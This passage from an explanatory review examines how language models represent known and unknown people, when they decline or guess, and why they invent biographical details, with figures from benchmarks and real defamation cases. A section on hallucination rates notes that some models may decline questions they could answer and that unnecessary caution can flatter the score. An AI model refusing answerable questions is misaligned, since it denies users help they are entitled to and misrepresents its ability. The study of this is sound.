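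Later training methods reduce the reversal curse without necessarily giving models a single record of each fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a model with a billion weights and raised its accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT-Large, an older model designed for this task, correctly answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45 percent.

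Both models scored zero on reversed questions when their training never required them to predict the entity asked for. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish these pairs from other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, though the probe could have missed a more complicated link.

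### From invented people to real ones

These results probably don't depend on the models being small. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same stages in models with up to 400 million weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that their findings held in later work with 20 million people and a model with a billion weights. The version of GPT-3 that showed the reversal curse had 175 billion weights. These studies don't show how long a stall would last in a modern model, or whether it would be visible while the model was learning thousands of other things.

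Models trained on ordinary text show hints of a similar order. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for watching models' predictions change during training, shows a small model learning to complete code and common phrases before it learns facts. In one example, the probability of "the" rises partway through training and then falls, while the probability of the right answer, "Tokyo", rises late and unevenly. This is only loosely like learning the population before individuals, because "the" is a common word rather than a typical answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also found that models become able to recall facts and to recognize them at different points in training, in an order consistent across model families and sizes.

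Assigning facts at random is a bigger limitation, because real names carry information. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied this by inventing 20,000 people whose surnames predicted some of their attributes. With probability ρ, a person got the value linked to their surname, and otherwise a random one. With 200 cities and ρ = 0.9, a model that knows only what each surname suggests is right 90 percent of the time, which lowers the no-knowledge baseline from a loss of 5.3 to about 0.85. Learning about individuals can then reduce the loss by very little, so training encourages it much less.

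As ρ rose, the models gave confident wrong answers that matched the surname. Wang, Dong and colleagues also trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about people who weren't in their training data. With stronger correlations, the models gave that answer less often for such people and answered fewer questions correctly about people who were in the data. Models with a billion weights did no better than smaller ones. Real biographies are full of such correlations, so the experiments with random facts probably understate how hard it is to get a model to learn about individuals.

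Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each invented person a unique name, as did Zucchet and colleagues. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, came close to testing people who share a name. For each of 1,000 names, they made up two conflicting sets of facts, described each set in five biographies and trained Llama 2 7B on all of them. In one set, Olivia Hamilton was born in Toronto in 1921, and in the other, she was born in Tokyo in 1878. The model tended to favor facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones, by 64 percent to 36. But Li and colleagues treated the biographies as conflicting reports about one person, and did not test whether the model could track two people named Olivia Hamilton separately.

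### Whether the distinction can be learned

The models in these experiments had no built-in marker for individuals, and at first their predictions about each person reflected only the population as a whole. They later learned facts about individuals that could not be inferred from information about other people. This is strong evidence that a system can learn about individuals without a built-in distinction between individuals and categories, at least when each individual has a unique name. Attention is not essential either, because Zucchet and colleagues saw the same stages after replacing it with a recurrent design, which carries information forward in a running memory.

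Unique names make the task much easier, though, because they identify which sentences are about the same person. Marcus thought that solving this problem needed special machinery. The models had to learn that names matter and then store facts under them, but they never had to determine whether two mentions of a name referred to one person or two, or whether two names referred to the same person.

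The random biographies also did not test whether a fact about an individual can override what is typical, because all 200 birthplaces were equally likely and so none was typical. The surnames that Wang, Dong and colleagues used do create exceptions. At ρ = 0.9, about one person in ten has a different value from the one the surname suggests. Accuracy on people the models had read about may have fallen because the models were losing these exceptions, or because they were refusing questions they could have answered. Scoring the exceptions separately would distinguish between these explanations.

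## How a model decides whether it knows a person

The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained partly distinguished people in their training data from people who were not in it. Larger models make this distinction more clearly, and chatbots use it to decide when to decline a question. But the distinction is mostly about whether a name is familiar, and a model can store a lot about someone and still lack the fact needed to answer a particular question.

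### Features for known and unknown names

A hidden state mixes many pieces of information, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, picked from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

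Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model knows something. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the cases in between. They then scored each feature at the last piece of the name:

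separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that responded to 90 percent of known players and 10 percent of unknown ones would score 0.8 for players, the difference between the two shares. For features that respond to unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for any kind of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds. A feature that worked only for songs would therefore rank low.

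The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to Michael Jordan, LeBron James, the movie *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Michael Joordan", a made-up player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All the words in the altered titles are common, so the feature must be responding to more than rare words. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were more active on these titles, and the known-entity features were less active.

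Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can guess two facts about someone it has no record of. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also raises the question of whether a model's knowledge of a person depends on how the name is spelled. The Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found in a Qwen model still responded to most misspellings of his name, so a model could retrieve facts about a person from a misspelled name even while treating the name as unfamiliar. The two studies used different models, so it isn't clear whether a single model does both.

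### Switching the features on and off

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect what a model does by adding a large multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and the end of the question. They used the chat version of the smaller Gemma model and 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined to answer some of the questions. When they boosted the unknown-entity feature, it declined to answer almost all of them, for all four kinds of entity. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

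Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers, for example to a question about Wilson Brown that the unmodified model had declined to answer. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. The results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

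The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot, but those features also controlled refusals in the chat model. It seems that the model learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar names while learning to predict text, and that chat training then connected this distinction to refusing.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a person from the end of the name. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to famous names. So a model that refuses to talk about a famous player after this intervention may have lost access to facts about him, as well as misclassifying him as unknown.

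Asking the model directly was much less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and boosting the features changed its answers only a little. The newer models that Wang and Song tested were far better at rejecting made-up names.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model that Anthropic released in October 2024, makes the same decision. Using a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, they built a copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers. For a given prompt, they graphed which features strengthen or weaken which others. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested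 it by changing the features' activity in the original model.

The first example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not know. When the model continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it outputs "Pickleball". This is reasonable for a system trained to predict text, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. But when a user asks the chatbot which sport Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him.

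In the second case, features related to sports still push the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the chatbot activate this group, so the model leans toward declining before it has processed the question. "Unknown name" features also activate it. They too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since the pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate them.

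When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". His name activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. The model treats everyone as unknown by default unless it recognizes the name, so it needs no evidence that Batkin is unfamiliar.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the question about Batkin, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

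Other interventions did not work as expected. Switching on the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan was not enough to make the model decline, although boosting a similar feature had been enough in Gemma. Interventions also had interesting effects only when they were very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found "only a part of the story". Across the whole study, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. These cases show that the mechanism exists in one model, but not how many of its refusals depend on it.

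### A familiar name and a missing fact

Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who is one of the study's authors.

Batson's name activated the "unknown name" features and none of the "known answer" features. Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known answer" and "known entity" features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy, and when they activated them for Batson, it invented a paper.

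The label "known answer" therefore overstates what the features detect. Lindsey and colleagues chose it after studying questions like the one about Jordan, where the model knew both the person and the answer. In the Karpathy example, the model knew the person but not the answer, and the features were still active. Ferrando and colleagues' features have the same limitation because the researchers counted a movie as known once the model got two facts about it right, even if it did not know who wrote the music.

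Checking whether a name is familiar works well for people the model has never read about and for people it has read about very often. It works worst for people in between, such as a researcher whose name appears on hundreds of web pages, few of which list the researcher's papers. The familiar name removes the model's tendency to decline to answer, and the absence of the requested fact doesn't restore it. The next section covers what the model uses to fill the gap.

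A check on whether the model knows a particular fact about a person would have to depend on both the person and the question. In "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model reads the name before it reads which fact is being asked for, so features at the name can only show whether it knows the person. The best place to look for a check on the fact is between the end of the question and the start of the answer.

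Ferrando and colleagues also searched a small Gemma chat model for features whose activity differed between questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, excluding questions it refused. The best feature responds, in ordinary text, to undisclosed information, as when the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, this feature's activity could be used to tell which was which about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

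So the model had some internal signal that its answers might be wrong, but it answered anyway. However, the questions covered both known and unknown entities, and the model gets most questions about unknown entities wrong, so part of the 73 percent could come from recognizing names. A cleaner test would use only people the model knows and check whether the feature distinguishes the facts it has about them from the facts it lacks.

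Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on a large set of questions to sort individual facts, rather than names, by whether each model already knew them. They then trained copies of each model further on seven equal-sized sets of questions and answers, with the share of facts new to the model ranging from none to all. The more new facts a copy was trained on, the more questions it got wrong on a separate test, and longer training made this worse.

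Training on new facts did not overwrite many of the old ones, which were still in the weights, but the model could no longer retrieve them. When Dimakopoulos and colleagues adjusted a single feature in the copies trained only on new facts, they recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. A copy trained only on familiar facts could also give between 72 and 87 percent of the recovered answers.

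The experiment by Dimakopoulos and colleagues shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has not stored the fact. A useful check would have to predict whether the model can retrieve a fact when asked, not just whether the fact is stored. They never trained the models to decline to answer, so the experiment does not test whether a model can detect which facts it lacks.

### How often current models guess

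Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024. For current models the best figures describe their behavior and not their internal features. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test by an independent company that evaluates AI models. It has 3,000 questions that models answer in their own words, on subjects including law, health, business and software. Its main measure of guessing is what the company calls the hallucination rate:

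hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50 percent means the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and declined to answer most of the rest. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of these figures are enough to calculate the others.

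Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
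| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

OpenAI's models are closer to Anthropic's than to Google's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate in mid-November at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

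Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly by a wide margin, but when it doesn't have the answer, it guesses more than half the time. Argon answers the fewest correctly of the four models and almost never guesses wrong. Fable 5.2 is about six times as likely as Argon to give a wrong answer to a question from this test.

### Why a low rate need not mean better records

Whether a model declines a question depends on how well it can tell what it knows and how sure it has to be before it answers. Developers can change how sure it has to be without making it better at telling what it knows. For example, they could reduce its hallucination rate to zero by making it decline every question.

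Unnecessary caution can even improve the rate. Suppose that a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 40 percent, because it got 20 wrong out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly. If it also declines 20 of the questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 20/70, or about 29 percent. But it still gets the same 20 questions wrong, so it is no better at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

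Several results suggest that caution explains much of the difference between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports results from an earlier version of the test, on which Argon had the lowest rate of any leading model, 15 percent. It also answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model. Either Argon had stored less, or it was declining some questions that it could have answered. On the same version, the rate for OpenAI's top model fell from 92 to 51 percent with the arrival of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), rose only modestly. (The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.)

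The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11 percent at high effort and 4 percent at medium effort, although its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, are the same at both. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can't have stored nearly as much as the leading ones, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent.

The rates are also hard to compare between models because they cover different questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers the fifth of the test that it failed to answer correctly, while Argon's covers about half. The questions Fable 5.2 failed are presumably harder, and may more often concern things it partly knows, which would make it more likely to guess. Some wrong answers may not be guesses, however. A model that has merged the records of two people with the same name would retrieve a false fact as confidently as a true one, and a check for missing records would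 not catch the error.

Even so, a low rate helps users. Carbon answers 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon and still gets only about one in twenty wrong, so a model can be cautious without giving far fewer correct answers. Later sections cover training that rewards a model for declining to answer.

### Noticing that no record exists

Models now do fairly well on the simplest form of the sixth test, declining to describe someone with a made-up name. But the check detects whether the model has information linked to a name, not whether that information is about the right person, so it should fail when an unknown person shares a famous person's name. If a user asks about a plumber called Michael Jordan, the name will activate the features for the basketball player and suppress the tendency to decline, unless the rest of the question counteracts them. In Wang and Song's tests,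 GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave ordinary people a celebrity's occupation, which looks like this kind of failure.

The evidence is weakest on whether a model can tell which facts it knows about a familiar person. The feature that predicted errors in Gemma suggests that models have some information about this, and the rates for Carbon and Argon show that a model can decline most of the questions it can't answer. But AA-Omniscience mainly covers professional and academic subjects, not people's lives, and it doesn't distinguish between questions a model can't answer because the subject is unfamiliar and those where it knows the subject but not the fact. A better test would include two questions about the same person, one that the model can reliably answer and one that it can't. A model that only checked the name would answer both or decline both.

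This weakness is more serious in biographies than in short questions, because a biography requires dozens of facts about one person. If the name is familiar enough for the model to begin, it must write about a birthplace, a school and a first job, and it may know only one of them.

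## Where the details in fabricated biographies come from

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus suggested in 2025 that when a model lacks a detail about someone, such as their birthplace or first job, it supplies one that is common among similar people. His main example is a false biography that described Harry Shearer as British, although he comes from Los Angeles. Shearer is an actor, comedian and musician, and many people in all three groups are British, so words for entertainers often appear near the word "British". Marcus compares the result to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made story, with the blanks here being a person's nationality, profession and claim to fame.

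The example is weak evidence about what a model has stored, because the biography came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Google's system bases these partly on web pages it has just found. The error could have come from one of those pages, or from a mix-up between two of them, rather than from anything the model learned in training.

### The errors in Shearer's biography

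What is typical of actors like Shearer doesn't explain "British" very well. Most actors on American television are American, including the rest of the main cast of *The Simpsons*, in which Shearer voices many characters. A model that filled in the most common nationality for someone with his career would have been right. A model guessing from similar actors might still write "British" occasionally, because chatbots usually choose words partly at random, according to their probabilities. If one in ten such actors were British, such a model would make Shearer British in about one biography out of ten. A possible explanation more specific to Shearer is that the system gave him the nationality of his character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*, in which he plays the bassist in a fictional British rock band.

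The biography also called that character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. Marcus says the name is made up and matches nobody he or Shearer knows of. However, it looks like a garbled version of David St. Hubbins, the name of the singer in the same fictional band. General knowledge about rock musicians would suggest only some plausible British name.

Another error connected Shearer with *Jaws*, a film he had nothing to do with. Successful film actors are often known for a famous film, so a model filling in details from the category might well add one. But no single film is typical of actors, so the category doesn't explain why the film was *Jaws*.

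The omissions fit Marcus's explanation better. The biography left out that Shearer co-wrote *This Is Spinal Tap*, wrote for *Saturday Night Live* and directed a documentary about Hurricane Katrina. Without these, he looks more like an ordinary actor. However, a three-paragraph summary has to leave out most of anyone's career.

Marcus's older example, a pet chicken, has a different cause even by his own account. In 2023, a reader sent him a passage in which a language model had written that he owned a chicken named Henrietta. He doesn't own one, and cognitive scientists typically don't either. Marcus suggests that the model may have given him a detail connected with another Gary, Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in its title.

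### Four possible sources

A false detail could come from at least four places. Fine-tuning, in the last row of the table, is further training that turns a model into a chatbot or prepares it for a particular task.

| Explanation | What the false detail should match | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in from the kind | What is common among people of the same profession, country or period | Giving the person a different profession in the question |
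| Borrowing from another individual | A true fact about somebody with a similar name or some other connection to the person | Removing whatever points to that other individual |
| Inference from the name | What is common among people with similar names | Changing the name |
| A default learned in fine-tuning | The answers that went with unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning | Changing those answers |

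One error can fit several rows. For example, Harry is a common British name, so a model could have called Shearer British without knowing that he was an actor. Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish the explanations, because a model that has borrowed a particular fact should tend to repeat it, while one guessing among many equally likely answers should keep changing its answer.

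### Defaults learned in fine-tuning

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that fine-tuning teaches a model what to do when it doesn't know. Some of the questions used in fine-tuning concern things the model never learned. It can't easily work out the right answers to those, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers look like in general. The best it can do is a single blind guess for all of them:

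blind guess = the set of probabilities P that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar examples

In ordinary fine-tuning, this is the mix of answers in those examples, and it does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that models would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this by fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For one copy, the answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. For another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both copies favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved toward an even spread and the second toward half B and half C.

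Trivia questions gave a similar result. One copy of the model was fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another copy was fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the answer just as often, but for questions chosen at random, and how often it gave that answer did not depend on how familiar the test question was.

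Rewards had the same effect as examples. Models guessed at unfamiliar questions when they earned two points for a right answer and lost three for a wrong answer or a refusal, but they refused when there was no penalty for refusing. A random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average, which is better than losing three but worse than losing none.

This is good evidence about why a chatbot answers at all. If its fine-tuning included complete biographies of people it had never learned about, it learned to write complete biographies of unfamiliar people. Kang and colleagues found that, on average, 47 percent of the claims in generated biographies were true after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 64 percent under their best system of rewards for true claims and penalties for false ones.

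The work by Kang and colleagues is weaker evidence about which false details a model chooses. They also asked for the plots of films and shows, including *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson. The model with ordinary fine-tuning described a small, yellow, furry dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. This plot fits the title and would suit many children's shows, so it isn't a fixed answer to every unfamiliar question. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to supply a plot, but the dog must have come from what the model had learned about similar stories. Kang and colleagues note that their theory covers entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar. The question about Shearer was partly familiar, since the biography got his best-known work right.

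### What a model can infer from a name

A language model can often infer a person's nationality from their name alone. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose among 99 nationalities for each test name. It was right 76 percent of the time, and 78 percent when it reviewed its first answer. The best of six conventional programs, all trained on about 60,000 names, was right 48 percent of the time. When the language model was wrong, it often still chose a nationality from the right region, such as Japanese for a Korean person.

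The names come from a dataset based on Wikipedia, so the model may have recognized some of the people instead of inferring their nationality. Recognition may also have affected the result in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, which reached 82 percent by pooling the nationalities of famous people with similar names. The model is remembering a fact about an individual if it recalls the person being tested, and otherwise it is guessing from facts about other individuals. This makes it hard to tell whether the model infers nationality from the name itself or borrows it from people with similar names.

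A language model can associate a first name alone with a particular person. *You are grounded!* (2020) studied this in older models, using names such as Abraham (Lincoln) and Albert (Einstein). Marcus's explanation of Henrietta requires only a similar link between two people named Gary.

The experiments on invented people with informative surnames provide cleaner evidence, because the models could not have recognized these people but still confidently gave wrong answers that fit their surnames. Models therefore infer some false details from names, but mostly details that names suggest, such as nationality and birthplace. Such inference can't explain why a model would connect Shearer with *Jaws*.

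### Guesses and memories inside the model

Inside a model, guesses based on a name also look different from recalled facts. Saynova and colleagues built a set of test prompts, PrISM, to separate the two in GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. Their examples of shortcuts were confident answers about invented people, which the model could only have based on the name or the wording. Their examples of recall were correct, confident answers about well-known subjects, excluding any that a shortcut could explain. They classed answers as guesswork if they changed when the question was reworded.

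They then repeated the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues had used to choose where to edit. Only recalled facts clearly depended on the middle feed-forward layers at the end of the name. Shortcuts and guesses depended more on late layers at the last word of the prompt. A small neural network given only the tracing results could distinguish between recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text without a fact 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

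Even these small models seem to do something different when they recall a fact than when they guess from a name. This is a problem for Marcus's broader claim, in *Humans versus Machines*, that everything a language model writes, true or false, comes from the same process of reconstructing which words are likely. His claim is fair as a description of the training objective. The difference between recalling and guessing also doesn't fully match the difference between true and false, because a guess can be right and a model can recall something false.

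### When a better-known person gets in the way

A model is most likely to borrow one person's details for another when the two have something in common and training text mentions one of them much more often. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a general form of this problem in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, a model may follow the one that dominated its training text and neglect the others. They found more errors as the imbalance grew, even when every statement in the training text was true.

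*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines the effect using pairs of statements that share most of their words. The two musicians called John Williams make a convenient example:

- Common statement: "John Williams" + "composer" → New York
- Rare statement: "John Williams" + "guitarist" → Melbourne
- Overshadowing: "John Williams" + "guitarist" → New York

The model processes "guitarist", but the word has too little influence to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as generalizing too far from the dominant pattern. That pattern may belong to one famous person, as here, or to a whole category, so overshadowing can produce either details borrowed from that person or category-level errors.

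*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists in which a wrong candidate competed with the right one. It attributes the errors to models following links between a person and a particular institution, award or field, even when the question rules that person out. The wrong candidate's general fame does not seem to explain the errors. That candidate was more famous in 61 percent of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those. A Claude model in its low setting erred on 17 percent of questions when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34 percent otherwise. For a GPT model in its high setting, the figures were 8 and 14 percent.

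That result is consistent with the John Williams example, where the composer's fame matters because the two men share a name, but it suggests that a model won't simply fill a false biography with facts about celebrities. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his own field that he did not write. The model could have borrowed from the paper's real authors or filled in what an AI researcher might have written, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

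### Why models guess at all

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation that doesn't mention categories. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong because his birthday is in the fall.

Other facts about a person don't predict their birthday, so a model can know the date only if it learned it in training. Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text, but someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary. If many birthdays appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all, and for those people the model has no reason to prefer the true date over the other 364. People rarely write that they don't know something, so a model that imitates their text will supply a date anyway.

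Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with judging. Any language model can also serve as a judge of whether a statement is true, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. A model that can't recognize a false birthday will therefore also produce false birthdays. For facts with no pattern, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

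error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found in no other example, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. In a well-calibrated model, answers that get a probability of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time.

Suppose s is 20 percent and there are a billion examples about birthdays. The second term is then 2/364 and the third is about 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 19 percent of the time. The birthdays it saw once are used only to estimate how many it never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing, and the model need not get them wrong. *Innovation* (2026) states that in the earlier version of the result, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the rate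 of false statements roughly equals the probability of the facts missing from the training text.

The limit applies to models that have just finished their main training. Developers could then teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero that most of these tests give for "I don't know". The researchers propose telling models in advance that wrong answers lose points. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure.

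### Whether the statistics replace the kind-level account

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess and how often they must be wrong, but not which wrong answer they will give. Their theorem deliberately assumes facts with no pattern, where every answer is equally likely. Most details in a biography do follow patterns. If somebody plays professional ice hockey, Canada is a much better guess than Brazil for where they are from, and a calibrated model should use that information.

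The two explanations complement each other. The statistical argument predicts that a model with no record of a fact will often answer anyway, and the person's category determines which answers are likely. Before the models trained on invented people had learned about any individual, their answers similarly reflected the whole population, but real models can use much narrower groups.

Kalai and colleagues provide a good example without treating it as one. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed in 2001:

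- ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University.
- DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from 2005 at Harvard.
- Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from 2007 at MIT.

The three titles and the years are all wrong. But each title would suit a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning, and the universities are the sort where such people study. The chatbots' answers evidently drew on information about what kind of researcher he was, and the differences between them suggest that the details were guesses rather than repetitions of one false fact. These errors support Marcus's account much better than Shearer's nationality does, although one or two of the titles could be garbled versions of somebody else's.

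Marcus also agrees with Kalai and colleagues that perfect training data would not stop models from making things up. To fix this, Marcus wants a new kind of system that treats facts as basic units, while Kalai and colleagues think changing how tests are scored would help a lot.

### False claims about real people

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story did contain the real number and gender of his children and the name of his home town, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the privacy group that filed a complaint for him in Norway.

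The kind-level account can explain the 21-year prison sentence, which is the longest ordinary term in Norway and so a natural guess for a Norwegian who has murdered two children. It doesn't explain the murders, because few Norwegian fathers are murderers. The murders might reflect the mix of people in the training text. Private individuals rarely appear in the news by their full names, and crime is one of the reasons they do, so criminals may be far more common among the people with unfamiliar Norwegian names there than they are in Norway. This is speculation, and the story could equally have come from a real case.

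The true details are the most puzzling. ChatGPT could have guessed how many sons Holmen had, but his home town is harder to guess. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that it is unclear how ChatGPT got these details. If they came from stored knowledge, the model had some record of Holmen, which may have been enough to stop it from declining to answer.

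ChatGPT now searches the web when somebody asks about a person, and noyb reports that it no longer makes the claim about Holmen. The group had earlier complained that ChatGPT got a public figure's date of birth wrong, an error similar to the one about Adam Kalai's. OpenAI replied that it could block the date in certain answers but could not correct it.

Searching the web can also introduce false details. In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax canceled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading online, falsely, that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) traced the claim to a Google AI summary that had combined his biography with that of another man with the same last name, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation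 apologized. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026, but Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that he dropped the case in July.

Here the system borrowed from a namesake, which nothing about fiddlers in general would have predicted. It failed to keep the two men distinct, even though every source might have been accurate. As with Shearer, the system was probably working from web pages, so it may have misjudged whom a page was about, a mistake it could make even if the model had stored perfect records of both men.

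### How much the kind explains

The kind-level account works best for details that have a typical value and that the model has no record of. It explains why a false dissertation title suits the author's field and why a false prison sentence suits the country. It explains little about details with no typical value, such as birthdays, and it fails for details that would be odd for anyone of the kind, such as Henrietta or MacIsaac's supposed convictions. Borrowing explains the odd details better, and it may also explain more of Shearer's biography.

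No published study seems to have taken a large sample of false biographical details and measured how many come from each source. A study could repeatedly ask models about obscure people who are unusual for their category, such as American players of a mostly British sport. If models fill in missing details from the category, their errors should lean heavily toward "British". Changing only the name, and then only the sport, would show which of the two the model's guess depends on.

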